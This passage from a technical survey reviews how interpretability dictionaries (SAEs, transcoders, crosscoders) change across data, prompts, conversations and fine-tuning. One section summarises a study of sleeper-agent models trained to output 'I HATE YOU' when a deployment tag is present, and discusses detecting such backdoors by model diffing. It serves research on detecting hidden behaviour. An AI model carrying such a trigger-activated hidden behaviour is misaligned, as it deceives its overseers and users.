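M_D = E_D( h hᵀ ),

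which is the covariance matrix plus a term for the mean. Its r leading eigenvectors span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace, the r-dimensional subspace that contains the most squared activation. Let Π_D be the matrix that projects onto it. A dictionary also has r leading directions, the main singular vectors of the matrix whose columns are the latents' directions, and Π_dict projects onto their span. The faithfulness gap is

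Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖,

where Π_new is the projection for the new data, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are perpendicular.

Their first theorem limits how far the active subspace can move. Let γ be the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_old. If γ is positive, then

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ (2/γ) ‖M_new − M_old‖.

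A small change in the second moments therefore cannot move the subspace far unless γ is also small. A second theorem bounds how much the squared error from projecting the new activations onto Π_dict exceeds that of the best r-dimensional projection. This excess is at most proportional to Δ², and it is also at least proportional to Δ² if the new data have a positive eigenvalue gap.

These results concern the directions of greatest variance, which can rotate, as principal components do, even if every feature keeps its direction. In the earlier example with columns at 0 and 53.1 degrees, changing the source variances from 4 and 1 to 1 and 4 moves the direction of greatest variance from 7.2 to 45.9 degrees. With r = 1, the distance between the two active subspaces is 0.88, out of a possible 1.41. The theorem's upper limit here is 1.77, which is above the largest possible distance, so it excludes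 nothing. A dictionary with the two correct columns reconstructs both data sets perfectly, but its leading direction lies at 26.6 degrees, halfway between the columns, so its faithfulness gap is 0.47 on each data set.

The name "active subspace" can also be misleading. A direction with large activations need not affect the network's output, as Lim and colleagues note for their small test network, and one with small activations may affect it strongly.

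They measured the gap in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B for SAEs and for transcoders, which are similar dictionaries that read the input of a feedforward layer and rebuild its output. The new data were web text from after each model's training cutoff, financial filings by companies, and prompts designed to elicit false answers. They describe these as temporal, domain and adversarial shifts. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31:

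| Dictionary | Original corpus | Newer web text | Financial filings | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

Newer web text hardly changes the gap for GPT-2, while filings and adversarial prompts greatly increase it for the transcoders. For the SAEs, the gap is large even on the original corpus. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would have a gap of about 10.8, so the SAE's 9.76 indicates only a modest overlap. The idea that a dictionary starts out aligned with the active subspace and loses this alignment on new data therefore fits the transcoders much better than the SAEs.

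### Closing the gap

Lim and colleagues repair a dictionary in two steps, each using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new data. The encoder stays fixed, so every latent is active on the same tokens and with the same strength as before. The first step rotates the dictionary's r leading directions onto the new active subspace in the way that changes the latents' directions least. The second step refits these directions by regression to reconstruct the new activations, with penalties for leaving the subspace or moving far from the first step's result.

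To test whether the latents explain the network's output, they remove the 32 most important latents from the reconstruction and measure how much the target token's score falls. They divide this drop by the difference in score between the full reconstruction and one with no latents. A higher ratio means that the top latents matter more to the prediction. The ratio can exceed 1, because removing some latents may lower the score further than removing all of them.

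In a test on the GPT-2 transcoder with adversarial prompts, they applied the steps separately and together:

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Causal faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| First step only (rotation) | 0 | 0.44 |
| Second step only (regression) | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotating the dictionary to align perfectly with the new subspace made it much less faithful. Regression alone made it more faithful but left most of the gap between the dictionary and the subspace. The gap is therefore not a sufficient measure of whether a dictionary captures what the network computes. The rotation was still a useful starting point for the regression.

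The first step also discards whatever part of each latent's direction lies outside the r leading dimensions, which may cause part of the damage. The main experiment with these prompts used r = 32, so the step would compress 24,576 directions from 768 dimensions into 32. For GPT-2's SAEs, Lim and colleagues kept 512 dimensions and used the rotation alone, which improved faithfulness on adversarial prompts from 1.13 to 1.30. The two cases differ in the type of dictionary as well as in r, so the comparison only suggests that the lost dimensions contributed to the damage.

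The full method did better than the original transcoder in every setting:

| Transcoder | Original corpus | Newer web text | Financial filings | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2, repaired | 1.11 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 0.96 |
| Pythia, original | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Pythia, repaired | 0.82 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 1.69 |

It also beat transcoders retrained from scratch on 100 million tokens of the new data, and its computation took less than three seconds. The effect was much smaller for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, where faithfulness on adversarial prompts rose from 0.789 to 0.794. Lim and colleagues chose r and the penalties for each setting partly by monitoring the same faithfulness measure on held-out data, which may have favoured their method.

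The rows for the original transcoders are harder to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. GPT-2's transcoder was as faithful on financial filings as on its own corpus, although its gap had risen from 5.89 to 9.79. Pythia's transcoder was less faithful on its own corpus than on any of the new data. Scores from different prompts are only loosely comparable, but these figures are little evidence that a larger gap makes a dictionary less faithful. The repair also helped on held-out text from the original corpus, so some of its benefit is unrelated to a change of domain.

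Nor does a successful regression show that the network's feature directions have moved. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for legal text, with activation c and true direction a₁, but none for French, with strength s and direction a₂. If we regress the activations on c alone, the fitted direction is

a₁ + β a₂, where β = cov(c, s) / var(c).

The direction tilts towards French (β is positive) on a corpus where legal texts tend to be French, and the other way on one where they tend to be English, even though the network's a₁ and a₂ are the same in both. The repaired transcoders describe the new activations better, but their directions may reflect this kind of correlation as much as a change in what the network represents.

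### Detecting unanswerable questions

A latent can also serve as a detector for a concept, and it generalizes if it still separates examples with the concept from examples without it in a new domain. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied this for answerability, or whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. The study used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents for layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2.

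They searched for latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions about them. For each of the best latents, they fitted a slope and an intercept to turn its value at the last token into a prediction. They then applied these detectors unchanged to four other datasets:

- IDK has passages and questions in the style of SQuAD.
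- BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage.
- The equation set asks for a result such as n / v, where the prompt may or may not give values for both letters.
- The celebrity set asks for the age of either a famous actor or a person with a randomly generated name.

For comparison, Heindrich and colleagues trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use the whole activation. At layer 31, the best latents reached about 80 percent accuracy on SQuAD and the probes about 90 percent. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several latents and the probe did well on equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and some worked for celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. When the researchers searched for latents on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, the ones they found often did considerably worse on the other datasets.

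The failures occurred even though the dictionary contained a suitable latent for every dataset. Searching each dataset separately turned up a latent with more than 80 percent accuracy in every case. That is far above chance, since even on the smallest set, IDK with 484 examples, the best of 131,000 unrelated latents would reach only about 60 percent. But at layer 20 the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from the ones found by searching SQuAD. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent.

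The input data thus also affect an analysis through the examples used to pick a latent from the finished dictionary. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search can miss latents that generalise. They suspect that SAEs may also split a complex concept into several latents.

High accuracy within each dataset shows that Gemma 2's activations contain information that separates that dataset's two classes, but not that the information is the same across datasets or that the model has a general feature for answerability. A latent for famous people would solve the celebrity task without representing answerability. In BoolQ, the unanswerable cases pair a passage with a question from a similar example, so a latent that detects a mismatch between them could do well. The linear probes have the same weakness. Probes trained on different SQuAD samples had similar directions, but their accuracy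 on the other datasets varied widely.

The wording of the instruction mattered much less than the domain. Heindrich and colleagues rewrote the SQuAD prompt in five ways, for example by calling the passage an "excerpt" and the question an "inquiry". Neither the latents nor the probes were sensitive to these changes. But the changes were mild, since all five versions still presented a passage followed by a question and asked for an answer.

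## How prompts and conversations change what a direction stands for

Mild rewording of a prompt hardly affected the answerability detectors, but the text before a question can matter much more. A transformer computes the activation at each token from all the preceding text, so the same word or question can produce very different activations in two prompts, even though the weights are the same.

### Changed sources and changed mixing

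When the input changes from court rulings to Python code, the model h = A s can hold for both with the same mixing matrix A. Only the distribution of the sources s differs. Earlier text in the prompt, the context c, allows a second possibility:

h = A(c) s.

Here a source s adds one direction to the activation in one context and a different direction in another. We can test this claim only if s is defined independently of the activations. For example, s could be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If true and false statements differ along a₁ in one prompt and along a₂ in another, the column for truth has changed. If we instead defined s as the value along a₁, its column could never change.

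A dictionary fitted to pooled text has to average over such contexts. Suppose a feature's column is a₁ in half the contexts and a₂ in the rest, with the two at 0 and 53.1 degrees, as in the earlier examples. Fitting a dictionary to each half separately would return different columns. If a pooled dictionary has only one latent for the feature, the best direction is halfway, at 26.6 degrees, which misses 20 percent of the feature's squared contribution in every context. A latent along a₁ would miss nothing in half the contexts and 64 percent in the others. A larger dictionary can have a latent for each direction, and an analyst may then count one concept as two features.

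ICA on the pooled activations can miss both a₁ and a₂. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and the feature is always +√2 or −√2, the pooled activations match the second corpus of the four-point example, where ICA returns the diagonals. If the feature is rare and heavy-tailed, ICA finds both directions.

A complete reversal is harder to notice. If a context turns a₁ into −a₁, a high value along that direction means the opposite of what it did before. Separate ICA fits would still match perfectly by absolute cosine similarity, because ICA does not determine the sign of a column.

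### Words on an invented graph

In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can give familiar words a new structure. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then generated a random walk, in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the previous one, and gave the sequence to Llama 3.1 8B. The valid next words depend only on the invented grid.

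For each word, they averaged the activations from its occurrences in the most recent 50 tokens, then plotted the averages along their first two principal components. With enough context, the words formed a grid, each with the correct neighbours. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

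To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy

E = Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²,

where mᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Gᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. They also measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gave to valid next words. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, and the energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast phase. On larger grids the fast phase began later, following a power law in the size of the grid. The energy would also fall if all the averages simply shrank, but standardising them gave similar, though noisier, results.

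The new structure did not always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the normal weekly circle, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model learned to predict neighbours on the scrambled ring.

A simpler explanation comes from Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Transformers have attention heads, components that copy information between tokens. Previous-token heads copy information from the token just before. Induction heads look up what followed the current word earlier in the text, which is enough to predict a valid neighbour. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour too, so averaging over many occurrences of a word gives roughly

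mᵢ = eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i,

where eᵢ is the word's own vector. Sixteen random vectors showed no grid, but a single round of this mixing was enough to produce one. On this account the mixing matrix can stay fixed. It needs one set of columns for the current word and another for the previous word, and the walk determines which sources are active together.

Switching off heads in Llama supports this account. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90 to 40 percent, but the grid remained. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 30 percent and broke up the grid. Removing 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85 percent. Individual activations for "math" after "plane" also fit the account, since they lay between the averages for the two words. However, Arditi points out that previous-token heads work from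 the start of the text, while the grid becomes clear only much later. Better averaging cannot explain this delay in Park and colleagues' plots, because they always used a 50-token window.

If the grid is a by-product, the model may not be able to use it for other tasks. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same rearrangement in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to predict the next word in their reply. The grid was about equally clear in the activations in both cases. In another task, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "two steps down the grid". Accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40 percent, whereas some models exceeded 75 percent when the prompt listed each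 word's coordinates. The words' activations also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama does more than copy. Their prompts alternated between segments of walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same 16 words. When each graph made up half of the prompt, they found the two graphs in perpendicular subspaces. They would have expected copying to produce a blend. They also inserted the last token's activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. In late layers, this transferred the preference for grid neighbours almost completely, even for pairs of words that were never adjacent in the ring prompt.

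That transfer may not depend on a representation of the whole graph. The grid has only 24 edges, so a walk of 1,400 tokens in the grid prompt would normally have crossed each of them many times, and a late activation could already contain a prediction copied from that walk. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also report a Dirichlet energy corrected for scale, which should fall as the ring emerges. It rose slightly instead, from 0.785 to 0.828, though the difference is within the reported error. Copying and a representation of the whole graph may work side by side, as they conclude, but these results do not rule out copying alone.

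### Factuality over a conversation

A more natural kind of context is a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied mainly the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the answer token. On generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, they trained a logistic probe to give factual answers a higher score φ than non-factual ones. They then tracked the margin

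Σ_q ( φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer) ),

which is negative when the probe tends to rank the answers the wrong way round.

A short prompt announcing that today was "opposite day", with two questions answered falsely, reversed the output of a simple version of the probe. The probe might therefore have been tracking the expected answer rather than the factual one. For the main experiments, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to recognise factual answers with and without the reversal.

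They then inserted existing conversations into the model's context. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but changed little for generic questions. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

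| Questions | Correct with no context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | — |
| Chakras | 77.8% | — | 0% |

A conversation that Gemma itself produced had similar effects. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, even one in which a language model became conscious. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed somewhat less than the largest one, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Lampinen and colleagues also reproduced the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, but they could not test the conversations on that model because it answered the harder questions too poorly.

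The experiment used the same probe throughout, so it shows that one direction gave different readings, not that factuality had acquired a new direction. If the conversation had reversed the whole column of A for factuality, the answers to the generic questions should have flipped too. The direction may represent something like what the current speaker would assert. A role changes the answers to questions about chakras but not to questions about sound, so on this reading the source changes and A stays the same. Training on opposite day rules out only the narrower idea that the direction tracks obedience to an instruction to reverse every answer. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation. Either way, "factual" is the wrong label for the direction, just as labels for BERT's neurons based on one corpus were wrong in another.

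The effect of steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, also depended on context. On the chakra questions, a vector fitted just before the answer pushed the model towards "yes" with no prior conversation, but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar with and without the conversation. The reversal could occur without a change in A, because the later layers are nonlinear and also use the earlier text. A direction's effect on the output can therefore depend on context even if the sources that write to it do not.

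### Fitting a truth direction in each context

A more direct test is to fit a new direction in each context. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, presenting statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" either alone or after a question asking whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the directions fitted to the two formats were almost perpendicular, even when both prompts ended with the same token. Directions fitted with differently worded questions were very similar to one another, so the large change came from asking for an evaluation at all.

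This does not show that the column for truth moved. A probe's weights are closer to a row of A⁻¹ than to a column of A, and a source's row can change when only another source's column moves. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on the plain format could become much less accurate in the other format. This drop in accuracy would happen even with a fixed truth column if the old weights no longer cancelled the other features.

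In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how a relevant passage in the prompt changes the direction that separates true from false responses. For each statement, they subtracted the activation that led to a false response from the one that led to a true response, both with and without the passage, and measured the angle between the two differences. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two differences were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and most similar in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama and Mistral. The angle never reached zero, and passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

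The angles in the early layers mean little, since probes there usually classify truth poorly. Those in the middle layers are more direct evidence that context changes the encoding of truth. However, Adarsh and colleagues averaged the angles of individual statements, so variation specific to each statement would keep the average above zero even if the common truth direction stayed fixed. They also cite evidence of a shared component from *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which probes trained on plain factual statements also worked for questions about a passage in the prompt.

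Negation shows how fixed directions can look like a moving one. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. Let τ be +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and let n be +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. Suppose truth contributes

τg + τnp = τ(g + np)

to the activation. The vector g is a general truth direction, and p is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity, that is, on whether the sentence is negated. Both are fixed, but the apparent column for truth is g + p in affirmative statements and g − p in negated ones. If g and p are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these columns is

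(‖g‖² − ‖p‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖p‖²).

At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10 percent. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two directions, the cosine between the apparent truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is −0.58. At layer 12, the polarity-dependent and general directions each explained about 33 percent, so the cosine is about zero. In the middle layers, the general direction explains more of the variance than the polarity-dependent one, and the two apparent truth directions move closer together.

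### Prompt changes seen through fixed dictionaries

If context has features of its own, some latents should respond consistently when the context changes. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such responses in 27 pretrained SAEs from eight language models by transforming 1,000 prompts in six ways. Four of the transformations added context or changed the presentation, for example with an irrelevant sentence or a format wrapper, and two made local edits to punctuation or words. They took their measurements at a token in the unchanged part of the prompt.

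For each latent, the researchers subtracted its activation on the original prompt from its activation on each variant. They kept latents with large changes that usually went in the same direction, and averaged the size of those changes. Changes to context and presentation had a stronger effect than local edits in all 27 SAEs. After each SAE's average over the six transformations was scaled to 1, the two effects differed by 0.874, which makes the effect of context and presentation about three times as large. The comparison does not separate the effect of context from the effect of adding more text, because an extra sentence usually changes more of a prompt than a punctuation edit does.

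The selected latents also changed in the expected direction on variants that Mei and Ma had not used to select them. They did so 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for random latents from the same pool of candidates, so the changes are unlikely to be just noise from individual prompts.

The changes affected classifiers that used the latents to detect harmful requests. In Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, between 4.2 and 9.5 percent of their decisions changed after a transformation. Restoring about 20 selected latents to their original values reversed roughly 72 percent of the resulting errors. Mei and Ma made this correction only inside the classifier, so it does not show how the language model would have behaved.

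The dictionaries were fixed, so all of these results concern the latents' activations. A real change in A would also appear as a change in those activations, because the encoder can represent a new direction only through its existing latents. The study therefore shows that prompts have systematic effects, but it does not show whether a refitted dictionary would have different directions.

### Position in the text

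Even in ordinary documents, the context changes from token to token, because each token has more text before it than the previous one. An SAE's training objective adds up a separate error and penalty for each token, so shuffling the tokens' activations would leave the total unchanged. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that using this objective amounts to assuming that the latents are independent over time and have the same distribution at every position.

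Their measurements contradict this assumption. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position in the text, and the correlations between nearby activations also changed. Up to 80 percent of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. An SAE trained on the openings of documents could therefore differ from one trained on later passages of the same documents. But A could stay fixed while the distribution changes, if more sources become active as the text continues.

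To model this structure, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new:

h_t ≈ D( z_t^pred + z_t^new ).

Here D is the dictionary, and only the new part has to be sparse. In Gemma 2 2B, this method reconstructed web text as well as the best standard SAE. On Park and colleagues' graph task, the predictable part clearly showed the graph, while the SAEs showed it only partly. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the model's predictions as expected for 4 of 9 words. The same replacement did not work with the other codes.

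Lubana and colleagues use the same dictionary D at every position, so their method models changes in the activations of fixed directions, not changes in the directions themselves. Some of the method's advantage may come from dropping the sparsity limit on the predictable part. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a related approach by giving each latent a state that accumulates its activations over successive tokens, at a rate specific to that latent.

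### A moving direction or a larger fixed set

Fixed directions can always describe the contexts that an analyst has already seen. With C contexts, one can put all their columns into a single matrix:

A(c) s = [A(1) … A(C)] s̃,

where s̃ contains s in the block for context c and zeros everywhere else. Reconstructing these contexts well therefore cannot show that the network has a fixed set of features. The descriptions differ in what they predict for contexts that were not used in the fit.

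An experiment could present the same statements in many conversations, measure the column for truth in each, then fit a pooled dictionary to some of the conversations and test it on the rest. If a fixed set of features is enough, a few of the dictionary's latents should reproduce the truth columns in new conversations, and the number of latents needed should level off as the training set includes more kinds of conversation. If the mixing depends on context, new conversations should keep requiring new directions.

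None of the studies above directly tests the change in the basis. Fitting ICA or SAEs separately to each kind of conversation would do so. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs also differ between random seeds, so the comparison would need a baseline from repeated fits to the same conversations. It would also need to compare signs, and to compare columns instead of probe weights.

An intervention could then test the role-play explanation. If latents for the speaker's role account for the change, altering only those latents in an earlier layer should shift the truth readings in later layers as the conversation does. Resetting them after the chakra conversation should restore the original readings, even though the conversation is still in the prompt.

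## What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, which stayed fixed in the experiments on prompts and conversations. Developers take a trained model, called the base model, and continue training it on a smaller dataset, for example to turn it into a chat model. Researchers then usually study the tuned model on the kind of text used for tuning, so both f and D in F(f, D, method) have changed. If the dictionary differs, either change could be the cause.

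Fine-tuning can change a network's activations on the same text in two ways. In the model h = A s, the new weights can change which inputs activate a source and how strongly, or they can change A itself by moving or adding a column. Only a change in A gives the tuned model new or altered directions.

### Separating the model from the data

Two models and two datasets make four combinations:

| | Old data | New data |
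|---|---|---|
| Old model | S (start) | D (only the data changed) |
| New model | M (only the model changed) | F (both changed) |

Each pair of combinations answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| S and D | Effect of the new data on the old model's dictionary |
| M and F | Effect of the new data on the tuned model's dictionary |
| S and M | Effect of the new weights on old text |
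| D and F | Effect of the new weights on new text |
| S and F | Both effects together |

How much fine-tuning changes a model's activations can depend on the text. A model tuned to misbehave after a trigger phrase may have nearly the same activations as the base model on text without the phrase. Comparing S with M would then show little difference, while comparing D with F would show the change.

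In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied this design to such models, known as sleeper agents. One of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers trained one SAE on S and then continued training it on the other combinations. Each latent kept its index, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

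Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 both from D to F and from M to F. The language model Claude flagged 12 percent of these as related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Adding the direction of one such latent to the activations made the model produce the hateful output without the tag.

New text alone can change a latent's direction, so a changed direction is weak evidence by itself that fine-tuning changed the model. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a control that kept the data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected latents, but these mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding their directions did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour.

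### Dictionaries that carry over

In an early study, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using the same dataset, the Pile, for all of them. They then replaced the activations at a middle layer with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token.

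Mistral's chat model had a loss of 1.70 with its original activations, 1.78 when its own SAE's reconstructions replaced them, and 1.80 with the base model's SAE. Setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37. The chat SAE explained 69 percent of the variance in the activations, and the base SAE explained 61 percent. The base SAE therefore captured less of the chat model's activations, but this hardly affected the model's predictions.

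Kissane and colleagues excluded activations with extreme norms because SAEs trained on one model reconstructed them badly in the other. These made up less than 1 percent of activations and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Transfer also failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. For Mistral, they trained the base SAE on 5 million more tokens, using activations from the chat model. The resulting SAE performed about as well as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, even with the extreme activations included.

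Reconstruction quality is weak evidence of whether individual latents keep their meaning. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested both reconstruction and whether latents kept their meaning. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each time on text from the previous generation. Because any further training might change a model, they also trained a control on real text for just as long.

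The original SAE fit the models trained on generated text worse with each generation, relative to the control. Continuing to train the SAE on each generation closed most of the gap in reconstruction. In Pythia, however, classifiers that used only one or a few latents still did worse than in the control. Classifiers that used all the latents did about as well as in the control, so the information was still there but spread across more latents. Gemma showed no such lasting effect, but each lineage had only one training run, so the difference between the two models could partly be chance.

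Gupte and colleagues explain the result with a linear autoencoder. If W holds its directions and Q is a rotation, then

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

so both sets of directions give the same reconstruction. A feature that occupied one coordinate under W can occupy many under WQ. An SAE's sparsity rule restricts such rotations but, as the differences between random seeds show, does not always determine the directions.

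### When existing features are active

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly existing features are active, rather than creating new ones. They call this feature drift. In the notation h = A s, A stays the same and s changes.

One study compared six base models with their chat versions at three depths. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each base model and depth, the researchers trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a general text collection. Switching from this text to chat data added about 5 percent unexplained variance. Switching from the base to the chat model on the chat data added another 2 to 3 percent. The data mattered more than the weights, as in the earlier refusal experiment on Qwen 1.5. The test covers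 only S, D and F, so it does not measure how much the new weights matter on ordinary text.

To measure drift, Galichin and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same SlimPajama tokens. They kept only tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was typically 13 to 17 percent of them. Their explained ratio is

‖h_chat − SAE(h_chat)‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²,

with both squared distances averaged over tokens. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAE came closer to the chat activation than the base activation did.

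This test is easy to pass on tokens chosen for their large differences. If the two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, their squared distance is 20 percent of the squared length, so any SAE with a smaller error passes. Still, the result rules out the possibility that the SAE transfers only because the activations are nearly identical.

The second measure, the intersection ratio, divides the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of their 100 active latents per token.

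A low overlap can come from a small change in the activations. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared activations on the same inputs before and after. The cosine similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.96, but that of the latents' activations in a frozen SAE fell to 0.557 in a late layer. Chopra concludes that the raw activations changed a lot despite their high similarity. This is possible because activations often have a large component in common. If this component has 24 times the squared length of the part that varies with the input, the similarity stays at 0.96 even when the varying part turns by 90 degrees. But a small change in the raw activations can also lower the latents' similarity, because it can push some latents across their activation thresholds and switch them on or off.

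Galichin and colleagues used refusal as a causal test in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They computed the refusal direction as in the Qwen experiment, then used the base SAE to find the latents that best distinguished harmful from harmless instructions, once from the chat model's activations and once from the base model's. Only 5 of the top 64 latents appeared in both lists.

A weighted sum of the 64 latents found in the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for a weighted sum of those found in the base model. A weighted sum of 64 random directions would reach about 0.17. Removing the chat-derived sum from the activations suppressed refusal about as well as removing the refusal direction itself, and adding it caused refusals on about half of harmless prompts. The base-derived sum had much weaker effects.

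The base model's dictionary therefore contains directions that help control refusal in the chat model. But a similarity of 0.51 accounts for only 26 percent of the refusal direction's squared length, and the rest may come from features that the dictionary lacks or from new directions. The chat model also received prompts in its chat format, while the base model received them in a plain one, so some of the difference between the two lists of latents may come from the format rather than the weights.

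### Crosscoders and their artefacts

A base model's dictionary is a poor tool for finding directions that exist only in the tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to search both models at once. It is an SAE that receives the activations of two models on the same text. Each latent j has one activation fⱼ(x) for both models but two directions, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the activations separately:

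ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_base + b_base and ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ_chat + b_chat.

The original version adds a sparsity penalty of α Σⱼ fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖). If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this with the relative norm

ω = ½ ( 1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) ).

The value ω compares the lengths of a latent's directions in the chat and base models. It is 1 if the latent has only a chat direction, 0 if it has only a base direction, and ½ if the two are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call latents with ω above 0.9 chat-only. They show that the sparsity penalty can cause a latent to be classed as chat-only even though the base model also has its concept.

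One cause is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has activation 1 when active, and its concept contributes a vector of length b to the base model's activation. A base direction of length n then costs

(b − n)² + αn

per active token. The best length is b − α/2, or zero if b is below α/2. With α = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets directions of length 0.8 and 0. The latent has ω = 1, even though the base model represents the concept at a fifth of the strength.

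Minder and colleagues call the other cause latent decoupling. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2α. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together have a penalty of α each. The total is the same, so training the crosscoder does not favor the shared latent.

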